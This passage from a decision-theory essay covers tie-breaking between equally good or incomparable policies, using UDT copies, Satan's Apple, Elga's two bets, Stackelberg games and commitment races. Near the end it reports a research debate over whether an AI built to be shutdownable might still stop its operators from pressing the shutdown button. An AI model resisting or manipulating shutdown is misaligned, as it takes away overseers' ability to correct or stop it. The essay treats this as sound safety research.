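The policies AB and BA tie for best. Suppose copy 1 follows AB and copy 2 follows BA. Both choose A, so each has done its part of a best policy, but together they have followed AA and get nothing.

The first version of UDT evaluates one output at a time. In McAllister's account, a copy that sees the number 1 calculates the expected utility of returning A and of returning B. Both values depend on how likely copy 2 is to choose each letter. If the algorithm's "mathematical intuition" M treats the two letters as equally likely, A and B are each worth 5 and the calculation favors neither. M could instead predict that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B, and both predictions would come true. But the reverse predictions would also come true, so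 whoever writes M has to break the tie.

UDT1.1 ranks the four policies in the table and selects one with a value of 10, which rules out AA and BB. Each copy then looks up the letter for its number. *UDT1.01* compares the versions of an agent in different situations to players in a large game who all want the same thing. Even such players can reach an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another, so they need to settle the whole policy at the start.

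Ranking whole policies doesn't break the tie, however. McAllister defines f\* as the mapping that maximises expected utility, but here AB and BA both do. If each copy tosses its own coin to decide between them, the copies select the same policy half the time and choose the same letter the other half. Each copy's expected utility is then 5, the same as if they chose letters at random. If n copies must choose n different letters, n! policies tie for best, but separate picks succeed with a probability of only n!/nⁿ. This falls from 1/2 for two copies to 2/9 for three and less than 1 in 2,700 for ten.

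Copies of a program can avoid this by listing the policies alphabetically and keeping the first of the best ones, AB. This works only if every copy searches in the same order. UDT1.1 does so because it ranks policies before it uses its input. If each copy instead started with policies that assign A to its own number, copy 1 would find AB first, copy 2 would find BA first, and both would choose A.

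*UDT1.01* gives a more practical example, in which copies of an AI system work on an underwater construction site with poor radio reception. They divide the work by asking which policy would have been best for all of them. If the copies are equally good at every job, many ways of dividing the work will tie, and without a common ordering of the policies, two copies may turn up for the same job.

Selecting whole policies and breaking ties are separate tasks, and an agent may need to do either without the other. If AB gave each copy 12, it would be the only best policy, so there would be no tie to break. But copies that evaluated their letters separately could still settle on BA, because neither would gain by changing its letter alone.

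### When there is no best policy

In Satan's Apple, a case Meacham takes from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He will offer Eve the first piece in one minute, the second 30 seconds later, and each later piece after half the previous wait, so he will have offered her every piece within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which is a loss of 10 for her.

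Suppose Eve follows CDT or EDT and thinks her choice about one piece has no bearing on her other choices. Refusing this piece won't prevent her expulsion if she is going to take infinitely many others, and accepting it won't cause her expulsion if she is going to take only finitely many others. Either way she gains by accepting, so she accepts every piece. She gets the whole apple, which is worth 1, but she is expelled and ends up with −9.

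Judged from the start, the policy of taking only the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Ten pieces are worth about 0.9990 and eleven about 0.9995. No policy is best, because Eve can always improve on one by adding another piece, as long as the total remains finite. In such cases, Meacham permits any option whose value is close enough to the upper limit, which here is 1.

Suppose "close enough" means within 0.001. Every policy that qualifies includes the first nine pieces, because leaving out even the ninth would lower the total value by 1/512, or about 0.002. Each later piece is included in some qualifying policies and left out of others, so the rule permits her either to accept or to refuse it. The rule therefore never requires her to stop. If she accepts every piece, each acceptance belongs to some nearly best policy, but together they leave her with −9.

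Meacham acknowledges in a footnote that cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to, whereas standard decision theory requires her to ruin herself. The theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen require her to stop, provided she has actually planned or committed herself to do so at some point. Cohesive decision theory instead considers the plans she would have made.

Requiring Eve's past acts and her next one to fit a single nearly best policy wouldn't help, because however many pieces she has accepted, some nearly best policy includes all of those and the next one. She has to choose a stopping point and keep to it.

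Keeping to a chosen policy is harder for Eve than for the two copies. Once copy 1 expects copy 2 to follow AB, choosing A is also the best act at the time, so neither copy needs any resolve. But if Eve plans to stop after ten pieces, eating the eleventh would still gain her 1/2,048 and do no harm by itself. She would have the same reason to go past any other stopping point.

### Situations that the best policies never reach

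Policies can also tie because they differ only in a situation that never comes up. In the transparent boxes case, for example, suppose a perfect predictor considers only how the agent would respond to a full box. "Always one-box" then ties with "one-box if full, two-box if empty" because an agent with either policy never sees an empty box. If it does find one, it has presumably misjudged the predictor or failed to follow its policy, and the rule doesn't determine what it should do.

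Allowing for small errors breaks this tie. Two-boxing on an empty box adds $10 to the expected payoff if the predictor errs 1% of the time, and only a tenth of a cent if it errs once in a million times. But the policy that includes it does better on average at any error rate above zero. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten used this idea to refine the concept of equilibrium in games. He imagined players whose hands tremble, so every possible move has a small chance of happening, and kept only the equilibria that survive as those chances shrink to zero.

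The answer can depend on which errors the agent considers possible. Suppose an empty box could also mean that someone is running a test and will secretly pay $5,000 to anyone who leaves the $1,000. If a test is more than a quarter as likely as a prediction error, the agent should one-box when the box is empty. Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, so both can be arbitrarily small. To use this method, the agent needs an opinion about what would have caused an event that it considers practically impossible.

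In Meacham's own version of the transparent boxes, the two policies don't tie. The predictor predicts only whether the agent will take one box or both. If the agent's policy is to one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one, either prediction would come true. Meacham assumes the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. That policy is then worth only $1,000, while always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. The agent should therefore be disposed to leave the $1,000 beside an empty box, even though it expects never to see one.

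Two policies can tie because they differ only in a situation that the agent doesn't reach under either of them. Such a tie can lead to a worse outcome even when nobody is predicting what the agent will do. Suppose a traveller comes to a junction. The left road leads to an inn, which is worth 5 to her. The right road leads to a second junction, where she can turn towards an equally good inn or into a swamp, which is worth 0.

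| First junction | Second junction, if she gets there | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Inn | 5 |
| Left | Swamp | 5 |
| Right | Inn | 5 |
| Right | Swamp | 0 |

The second policy is as good as the first because a traveller who goes left never reaches the second junction. But suppose she goes right, as the third policy prescribes, and then turns into the swamp, as the second prescribes. Each act belongs to a best policy, so the rule permits both, and she ends up with 0.

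Allowing for small errors solves this problem too. If she has a 1% chance of taking the wrong road at the first junction, the second policy is worth only 4.95 and is no longer among the best. The remaining two both direct her to the inn from the second junction, so she can safely switch between them. But allowing for errors doesn't help the two copies, because if each has the same small chance of giving the wrong letter, AB and BA lose the same amount and still tie.

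### Infinitely many best rules

In some statistical problems, ties come from the way the agent evaluates its policies, not from conveniently chosen payoffs, which might seem to explain the ties so far. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) considers a policy maker who must decide whether to introduce a programme when the evidence can't fully settle whether it would help. For example, the results of a trial on volunteers may not carry over to everyone else. The regret of a decision is the welfare lost compared with the best decision she could have made had she known the truth. She has several possible priors and wants to minimise her expected regret under the least favourable one.

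A decision rule in this setting is a policy that assigns an act to every possible result of the trial. A rule can randomise, for example by introducing the programme with a probability of ¾. Infinitely many rules can be optimal when judged before the results are in, and many of them randomise. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that this happens when the trial is informative but leaves enough doubt about how its results apply to the wider population.

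Suppose the effect on volunteers is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the effect on the population may differ from it by up to 2 in either direction. The trial estimates the effect on volunteers with a standard error of 1. A rule is then optimal ex ante if it introduces the programme with an overall probability of ¾ when the effect on volunteers is +1, and ¼ when it is −1. The worst-case expected regret is 0.75. These are two of the rules that achieve this:

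| Estimate from the trial | Probability of introducing the programme: rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.93 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| −0.93 to 0 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Below −0.93 | 0.13 | 0 |

If the policy maker uses rule 2 for estimates above 0.93 and rule 1 for the rest, her worst-case expected regret rises to about 0.79. So she can't safely apply whichever optimal rule she likes to each estimate.

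She could avoid the tie by waiting for the estimate and only then minimising her worst-case regret. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues identify conditions under which the optimal rule is then unique. With the numbers above, she would introduce the programme with probability ¾ after any positive estimate and ¼ after any negative one. But this rule has a worst-case expected regret of about 0.99 when assessed before the trial, so by her earlier standard it is worse than any of the tied rules.

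### Ways of settling a tie

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. A shopper who wants soup has a reason to take a tin, but if the tins on the shelf are identical, she has no reason to take one rather than another, so she picks. This is sensible, because if she waited for a reason she would go without soup.

An agent can pick between tied policies in the same way if it picks a whole policy once and keeps to it. If it picks again for each act, it may end up with a mixture that is worse than any of the tied policies. The table compares several ways of settling a tie in the three cases. For Satan's Apple, "nearly best" again means within 0.001 of the upper limit.

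| Method | Two copies | Traveller | Satan's Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick again for each act | Can end with 0 | Can end with 0 | Can end with −9 |
| Draw at random for each act | 5 on average | 4.44 on average | About −9, if Eve tosses a coin for each piece from the tenth on |
| Draw one policy at random before the first act | 10 | 5 | At least 0.999 |
| Keep to the first suitable policy on a fixed list | 10 | 5 | 0.999, if the list starts with the fewest pieces |
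| Keep to an actual earlier plan | 10 | 5 | At least 0.999, if the plan was nearly best |
| Defer to the earlier self's preference | No help | 5 | No help |
| Allow for small errors | No help | 5 | No help |

In the three methods that work in every case, the agent chooses one whole policy before the first act and uses it everywhere. The choice can be random, as long as there is only one draw and every later act depends on it. For instance, the copies can toss a coin before they separate and both remember the result. Separate draws are particularly bad for Eve, because if she tosses a coin for each of the infinitely many pieces, she will accept infinitely many of them with probability 1.

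An actual plan needs less authority to settle a tie than it does in the toxin case, where it has to outweigh a reason to act differently. The traveller loses nothing by keeping to her plan, and each copy does best by keeping to the plan if the other does. Even someone who thinks past plans have no authority of their own can accept that each copy can use the plan to predict what the other will do. Eve's plan needs more authority because it has to outweigh the value of the next piece.

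But the general pre-commitment rule is supposed to cover agents that never made a plan. If two policies tie, there may be no fact about which one such an agent would have bound itself to. A person asked beforehand might have said AB or BA, depending on her mood. A deterministic program would have kept the first of the tied policies on its list, so it can find out what it would have done by running the search now. A person could adopt a similar ordering today and apply it to all her later decisions, but that would be a new convention, because she has no earlier preference to discover.

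### Letting the earlier self decide

Strotz's consistent planner sometimes expects to be indifferent later. It can then assume that its later self will do whatever the present self prefers.

The coin-toss investor can use the rule if her sure sum on heads is 10.4, because the gamble will then be worth the same to her. Before the toss, she values the plan of taking the sure sum at 4.52 and the plan of gambling at 4.30. The rule is attractive because if she later breaks the tie in favour of the sure sum, her position at the start is worth 4.52 and she gives up nothing after heads. If she had also been indifferent before the toss, the choice would depend on her preference at any earlier point where she had one.

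Siniscalchi makes this rule a separate axiom for a technical reason. His main axiom of sophistication applies when the agent will strictly prefer one of its later options. In that case, removing the other options doesn't change how the agent values the tree beforehand. If the axiom also applied to ties, removing either of two equally good options wouldn't change that value either. The investor would then have to value both of her plans equally before the toss, although she values them at 4.52 and 4.30. Siniscalchi shows that, for almost all the usual models, a stronger axiom of this kind would also rule out the common preferences in Ellsberg's urn. A theory that allows an agent's plans and later preferences to conflict therefore needs a separate tie-breaking rule.

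Deferring to an earlier self works only if that self had a preference. Before the copying, the agent is indifferent between AB and BA, so its copies can't resolve the tie by asking what it wanted. Eve can't use consistent planning, because it works backwards from the last choice and Satan's series has no last choice.

### Agents that share no labels

A fixed list works for the two copies because both use the same names for the letters and for each other. If nobody numbered them and they received exactly the same information, they would have to follow the same instruction, and the best they could do would be to choose each letter with probability ½, for an expected payoff of 5. If the numbered copies pick separately, they lose the advantage their numbers give them.

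Unnumbered copies can recover most of that advantage if they can exchange messages and toss independent coins. Each tosses a coin ten times, reads the result as a binary number and sends it to the other. The copy with the higher number chooses A and the other chooses B. They draw the same number with probability 1 in 1,024, in which case they can repeat the procedure. Separate random draws help here because they let the copies tell each other apart before selecting a policy.

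Machine learning researchers study a related problem called zero-shot coordination, in which agents that trained separately have to cooperate the first time they meet. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a method called other-play and illustrated the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. The players would earn 1 point if they agreed on one of the nine, but they have no agreement and no shared names for the levers. If each picks one of the nine at random, they have a one in nine chance of matching, so their expected score is about 0.11. Other-play therefore selects the tenth lever, which both players can identify because its score is different. When an agent can't share a tie-breaker with its partner, it may do better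 with a slightly worse policy that both can identify than with any of the tied ones.

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2021 that other-play doesn't remove every tie. Several policies can score equally well under other-play and still be incompatible with one another, so agents that trained separately may settle on different ones. They added a tie-breaking step and proved that the resulting method is optimal for a formal version of the problem. But they concluded that the formal version doesn't capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, which was to do without arbitrary tie-breaking. Off-belief learning, another method from 2021, trains each agent to treat its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, such as one that moves at random, and this makes training converge on a single policy. All the agents still have to use the same training method, so they need something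 in common before they meet.

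## What if two policies cannot be ranked?

A small improvement to one of two policies settles the choice if they are tied, but not if they are incomparable. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley describes someone who has no preference between a scuba diving holiday and a safari. She would prefer the scuba trip with $50 of spending money to the scuba trip alone, but she still wouldn't prefer it to the safari, so the two trips are incomparable for her. A much larger sum might persuade her, so the test needs an improvement that is small but that she definitely cares about.

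Having no preference between two options can't always mean that they have equal utility. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?*, someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same utility as anchovy, so pepperoni would be no better than mushroom.

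### Where incomparability comes from

Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, which means that for any two options, an agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Preferences may be incomplete because the options are good in different ways, or because the agent has limited insight into what it wants. One way to represent such an agent is to give it several utility functions and say that it prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. Two are enough for the holidays:

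| Holiday | Utility if diving matters more | Utility if wildlife matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Scuba and $50 | 11 | 5 |
| Scuba | 10 | 4 |
| Safari and $50 | 5 | 11 |
| Safari | 4 | 10 |

The money adds 1 in both columns, but it never makes up for the difference of 6 between the trips.

Incomparability can also come from imprecise credences. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Many philosophers think such evidence supports only an imprecise credence, such as 10% to 80%. A ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste is then worth anything from $10 to $80. Someone with this credence has no preference between the ticket and $40 in cash, or between the ticket and $41.

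*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) covers both sources at once. Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and shows that a set of expected-utility functions can represent preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms. A policy then has several ex ante values, one for each function. A policy is undominated if the agent prefers no other available policy to it. Several policies may be undominated without any being best.

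### A trap made of permissible steps

Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A, and let B be incomparable to both. An agent can take A+ now, or give it up and then choose between A and B. Suppose an act is permissible whenever the agent doesn't prefer an alternative. The agent may give up A+, because B is still available and it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It may then take A, because it doesn't prefer B to A. The agent ends up with A when it could have had A+.

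Bradley discusses a version by Brian Hedden in which each of two boxes holds one of the holidays. On Monday the traveller puts $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday she takes a box. If she puts the money in the safari box and then takes the scuba box, she gets the scuba trip without the $50 she could have had with it.

A tie can't produce this trap, because if A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B and the agent would have no reason to give up A+ for it. The traveller who might turn into the swamp would see her mistake at the second junction, but here the agent can examine each choice when it comes and find nothing wrong.

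However, the agent doesn't have to lose. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes preferences that force an agent into a sure loss from those that merely permit one. Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, an agent whose preferences never run in a circle that includes a strict preference can't be forced into a loss, even if it doesn't plan ahead. The agent in the trap meets this condition. It can keep its incomplete preferences and avoid the loss by adopting a stricter rule about which acts are permissible.

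### Choosing among whole plans

One such rule, from *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), is that the agent must not choose anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. After turning down A+, it can't choose A, so it chooses B.

This rule considers only the options the agent has already turned down, but sometimes the agent also has to consider what it could get later. Suppose it holds A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A+. If it keeps A, it has turned down only B, which is not better than A, so the rule allows this even though two swaps would have brought it A+.

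Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, compares whole plans. At each choice point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences and excludes any that it earlier judged worse than another available plan. In the trap, this gives the following results:

| Plan | Does the agent prefer another plan? | Permissible at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Take A+ | No | Yes |
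| Give up A+, then take B | No | Yes |
| Give up A+, then take A | Yes, taking A+ | No |

The agent can still choose either A+ or B at the start, but once it gives up A+, it must take B. With the two swaps, the rule excludes keeping A from the beginning.

The word "strong" refers to a rule for single choices in Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first excludes every option that is worse than another, then any option that it considers exactly as good as an excluded one. The second step matters only if the agent's preferences have unusual gaps. For example, it might consider X exactly as good as Y and prefer Z to Y, but have no view about how X compares with Z. It should then exclude Y, and therefore X.

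An agent that plans backwards has a further difficulty because it can't predict whether it will take A or B. In 1995 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested solving the problem once for each possibility and comparing the solutions. The agent should take A+ now if it assumes it would take A, but may do either if it assumes it would take B. Petersen shows that this method can still fail for agents whose preferences aren't transitive, but works when combined with his own rule.

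Dynamic strong maximality requires less of an agent than the general pre-commitment rule. As with a tie, the plan only has to settle a choice that the agent's preferences leave open, whereas the hitchhiker's plan to pay has to outweigh a preference. Petersen's rule also doesn't make a sophisticated agent take only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, since such an agent wouldn't carry out a plan to leave the $1,000.

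### Tossing a coin between incomparable options

An agent can safely choose at random between tied policies before it acts, but this is less clearly safe when the policies are incomparable. Suppose the traveller can also choose a beach holiday, worth 8 by both of her utility functions. She doesn't prefer it to the scuba trip, worth 10 and 4, or to the safari, worth 4 and 10. But tossing a coin between scuba and safari has an expected utility of 7 by both functions, so she prefers the beach to the toss.

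*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) questions this way of evaluating gambles. The principle of Negative Dominance says that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this principle conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Independence is the axiom that mixing each of two gambles with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better. The paper recommends looking for a decision theory without Independence. Such a theory could permit the coin toss, but it couldn't rank policies simply by requiring every expected-utility function to agree.

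### Elga's two bets

Elga uses a sequence of two bets to argue that imprecise credences are irrational. A woman's credence in rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%, and she cares only about money. Someone offers her a bet that wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Right after, she can take a second bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. She knows in advance that she will get both offers and that her opinion about rain won't change between them.

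| Bets she accepts | Result if it rains | Result if it stays dry | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the bet against rain | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Only the bet on rain | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so she may accept or refuse either one on its own. If that means she may refuse both in turn, she can give up a sure gain of $5.

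A rule that compares whole plans solves this problem as it solves the trap. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both at every probability, so she must not refuse both. The other three policies are undominated. Accepting only the bet against rain is best if the probability of rain is below 40%, accepting only the bet on rain is best if it is above 60%, and accepting both is best in between. She may refuse the bet against rain, but then she must accept the bet on rain, which she could have refused if it had been the only one on offer.

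But she shouldn't toss a coin to decide which single bet to accept. The toss has an expected gain of $2.50 whatever the probability of rain, while accepting both bets guarantees $5.

### Does the rule depend on irrelevant history?

Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets and rejects them all. One is for the woman to bet as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of her range, and so accept both. But she would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which is odd if her evidence is too vague to support an exact credence.

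Alternatively, her credence might narrow when she acts. If refusing the bet against rain narrowed her credence in rain to between 60% and 80%, she would then want the bet on rain. But choosing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. If acting did narrow credences this way, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

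Elga objects to rules about plans with the example of Sally, who also has an imprecise credence in rain and cares only about money. In one situation, Sally refuses the bet against rain and then considers the bet on rain. In another, she is offered only the bet on rain. When she considers that bet, her beliefs and the amounts she can win or lose from then on are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both. Yet a plan-based rule lets her refuse the bet on rain only in the second situation.

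If Sally dislikes breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, which changes the example. If she doesn't mind breaking them, Elga sees no more reason for a rule against breaking plans than for one against breaking mirrors. He raises the same objection to rules that allow each refusal but forbid the two together. He finds no other acceptable rule, so he concludes that a perfectly rational agent has exact credences. He doesn't claim that the evidence always picks out one exact number.

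Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not established his claim. One could resist it by accepting that a rational agent may refuse both bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi took this view, and held that an agent needn't use the same probabilities in two separate decisions. Elga admits that he has no further argument here and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. But the woman knows about both offers in advance and wants only money, so it is hard to see what could justify giving up $5.

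Seamus Bradley instead tries to explain why the earlier choice matters. He denies that an option is permissible just because the agent prefers no alternative. When preferences don't settle a choice, the agent has to pick, and Bradley thinks some ways of picking are more rational than others. By putting $50 in the safari box on Monday, the traveller commits herself to picking the safari on Tuesday. She is committed even if she hasn't thought about Tuesday, just as someone who asserts a claim is committed to consequences she hasn't considered. This commitment is therefore closer to the general pre-commitment rule than to an ordinary plan.

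On this view, Sally has the same preferences in both situations, but in one of them an earlier commitment also guides her pick. Elga could ask why she should honour it. Bradley answers that she has to pick somehow, and that a policy of honouring such commitments prevents her from ever giving up free money. He compares honouring one commitment to exercising on a particular Tuesday, which matters little in itself but is part of a worthwhile policy.

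This justification is better here than in the bomb case, because following the policy never requires an act that the agent ranks below an alternative. But it still justifies the policy rather than the act. As Bradley notes, Elga's argument relies on the principle McClennen called separability, and anyone who accepts separability can deny that Sally has any reason to follow the policy today. Defenders of resolute choice reject separability, so they can accept that Sally's situations differ.

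Another response, which Bradley credits to Sarah Moss, is that an agent deciding under such conditions identifies with one of its possible sets of attitudes and does what is best by that set. If the agent keeps to the same set throughout, it never takes a dominated series of acts. But this view also excludes compromises. Suppose the woman's credences were exactly 10% and 80%, with nothing in between. Accepting both bets would then be second best by each credence, so on this view she could never do it. A rule that excludes only dominated plans would let her accept both bets and take the certain $5.

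### Preferences that follow the chosen plan

The woman could also judge each policy by the least favourable probability in her range. Accepting both bets is then worth 5, refusing both is worth 0, and accepting only one is worth −5 or −7.5, depending on the bet. This ranks all the policies, but, as in Ellsberg's urn, her preferences may change after she learns something.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, try to prevent this by changing how the agent learns. In their main example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. Each of the agent's priors gives black a probability of 1/3 and red a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. After a ball is drawn, the agent learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red for a prize of 1. Whatever the agent plans, yellow pays 0 in one version of the problem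 and 1 in the other.

| When the agent evaluates the bets | Black | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, if yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Before the draw, if yellow pays 1 | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow", using every prior | 4/9 | 3/7 |
| After "not yellow", using selected priors, if yellow paid 0 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| After "not yellow", using selected priors, if yellow paid 1 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

The agent plans to bet on black if yellow pays 0 and on red if yellow pays 1. If it conditionalizes every prior on "not yellow", it prefers black in both versions and so abandons its plan in one of them. Hanany and Klibanoff let it drop some priors. It first conditionalizes a prior under which its chosen plan is at least as good as the other available plans with the same payoff on yellow. It can then add other conditionalized priors if the chosen plan's expected utility is at least as high under them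 as under the first. In this example, it keeps the priors that make the color it planned to bet on at least as likely as the other non-yellow color.

The agent's later preferences can even depend on how it broke a tie. Suppose yellow pays 0 and the agent can also choose a hedge that pays 4/7 if either black or red is drawn. Before the draw, the hedge and the bet on black are both worth 1/3.

If the agent picked the bet on black, it can keep only the prior that now gives black a probability of 4/7, so it becomes indifferent between the bet and the hedge. If it picked the hedge, it can keep every prior. The bet on black is then worth only 4/9, so the agent strictly prefers the hedge. Hanany and Klibanoff also describe a stricter rule under which tied plans stay tied, but they have no strong opinion on whether agents should follow it.

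They prove that if the agent still judges acts by the least favourable prior after learning, no way of updating will always preserve its whole earlier ranking of the available acts. The agent can keep the plan it chose optimal, but it cannot always preserve every comparison among the plans it rejected. Hanany and Klibanoff (2009), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extended the approach to other models of aversion to unknown probabilities. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, gave algorithms for it.

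Elga's objection to narrowing applies here if the priors represent what the agent believes about the urn. The agent keeps different priors depending on what yellow would have paid, even though that payoff is no evidence about how many balls are red. Hanany and Klibanoff liken their approach to rationalization because the updated preferences support earlier choices. An agent that shares Machina's view of past risks could keep every prior and still bet the same way, by continuing to count the payoff on yellow when it compares its plans.

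### Does the agent end up acting as if it could rank everything?

After giving up A+, an agent that follows dynamic strong maximality takes B and refuses A. An observer might conclude that it prefers B to A. A more general version of this worry, which Petersen calls "trammelling", is that after enough choices the agent might behave exactly like one with complete preferences.

To see how this could happen, let B+ be a slightly improved B, incomparable to A and A+. The agent takes either A or B+, then takes either A+ or B, and keeps both items. If it knows about both choices in advance, the rule excludes ending with A and B, because B+ and A+ would be better. Three results remain:

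| Items the agent keeps | A complete ranking that would explain them |
|---|---|
| A and A+ | A is better than B+ |
| B+ and B | B is better than A+ |
| B+ and A+ | A and B are equally good |

No complete ranking could explain keeping A and B, because A would have to be at least as good as B+ and B at least as good as A+. In this example, the rule excludes the only behaviour that would show that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

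Petersen replies that an agent can choose one option without having had to choose it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have walked towards the water. We would see the difference if we could give the agent separate decision problems. If it picks B over A+ in one problem, it may still pick A+ over B+ in another. An agent with a complete ranking couldn't do both, because B+ is better than B.

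An agent may also face choices it didn't foresee. Suppose it gives up A+ for B and then unexpectedly gets the chance to exchange B for A. An extended version of Petersen's rule forbids the exchange, so the agent has to keep B even though A and B are incomparable. Petersen proves that this effect is limited, at least when there are no chance events. If the options fall into groups, and are comparable within each group but not across groups, the agent always remains free to choose between the best options of different groups. For the traveller, the scuba trip with the most money and the safari with the most money never become ranked, however many offers she receives.

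The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal for AI systems that people can shut down. Such a system would lack a preference between earlier and later shutdown, so it wouldn't spend resources on pressing or protecting the shutdown button. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objects that Petersen's rule just moves the problem to when the system is turned on and picks a plan. If the button stays unpressed under that plan, the system may stop its operators from pressing it, just as if it preferred to keep running.

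Petersen answers that if several plans are permissible at the start, the system has no preference among them, and so no reason to manipulate the button to make one more likely. He agrees that this isn't enough to make a system safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements for that. When he replied, he had not yet worked out how a system that met all of them would behave. Until someone does, Wentworth's objection has force for anyone who has to rely on such a system, because the system will carry out only one of its permissible plans, and its operators need that plan not to involve manipulating the button.

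## What happens when several agents each have a best commitment?

A single agent may have no uniquely best policy because its options are tied or incomparable. When several agents can bind themselves, their commitments may conflict even if each agent has exactly one best commitment, because what an agent gains by binding itself depends on what the others do.

### The advantage of moving first

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm can commit first, it does best by producing 6. Its rival's best reply is 3, so the price is 3, the leader earns 18, and the follower earns 9.

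Only a leader that has bound itself can profit in this way. Once the rival has settled on 3, the leader could raise its profit to 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5, but a rival that expected the cut would not have settled on 3. As in Parfit's hitchhiker, the best commitment requires an act that isn't the best one at the time.

The value of a commitment can also depend on how the follower breaks a tie. Suppose a festival organiser announces whether she will use the park or the hall, and a caterer then brings either cold or hot food. The table gives her payoff first and his second.

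| | Cold food | Hot food |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 4, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Hall | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |

The hall is worth 3 to the leader whatever the follower does. The park is worth 4 or 0 to her, depending on what he does, and he earns 2 there either way. In the strong Stackelberg solution, an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, so she should commit to the park. In the weak solution, he does what is worst for her, so she should commit to the hall. According to *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), researchers who study Stackelberg games generally assume that followers play the equilibrium that is best for the leader.

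One defence of this assumption is that a leader can often break the tie herself. If the caterer preferred to serve cold food in the hall, the organiser could commit to a lottery with a 1% chance of using the hall. He would then bring cold food, and she would get 3.99. She would still have no best commitment, because a smaller chance would always be slightly better, just as another piece of apple was for Eve. But in the table, the caterer prefers to serve hot food in the hall, so any chance of using it gives him a reason to bring hot food. The organiser can't break this tie with a lottery, so her best commitment depends on what she thinks an indifferent caterer will do.

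### When both sides commit

Suppose that two drivers play Chicken, as Alice did earlier, but that each driver's payoffs are now as follows:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Go straight | 4 | 0 |

If one driver can commit first and show the other that she has done so, she commits to going straight. He then swerves, and she gets 4.

Suppose the two drivers commit at the same moment. If she thinks he will swerve with probability p, going straight is worth 4p to her and swerving is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, so she should commit to going straight whenever p is above ½. If each driver thinks the other will swerve with probability 0.6, going straight is worth 2.4 to each of them and swerving is worth 2.2, so both commit to going straight and they crash.

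According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expecting intelligent agents to avoid an outcome this bad for both of them confuses two ways of judging a strategy. A fight is always wasteful in hindsight, but the risk of one may be worth taking beforehand. Neither driver reasoned badly given what they believed. The general pre-commitment rule wouldn't have helped them, because each did what it requires.

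### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts have a reason to commit as early as possible. Such an agent gives in to any credible commitment it learns about, because resisting would leave it worse off. For the same reason, it can expect others to give in if they learn about its commitment before making theirs.

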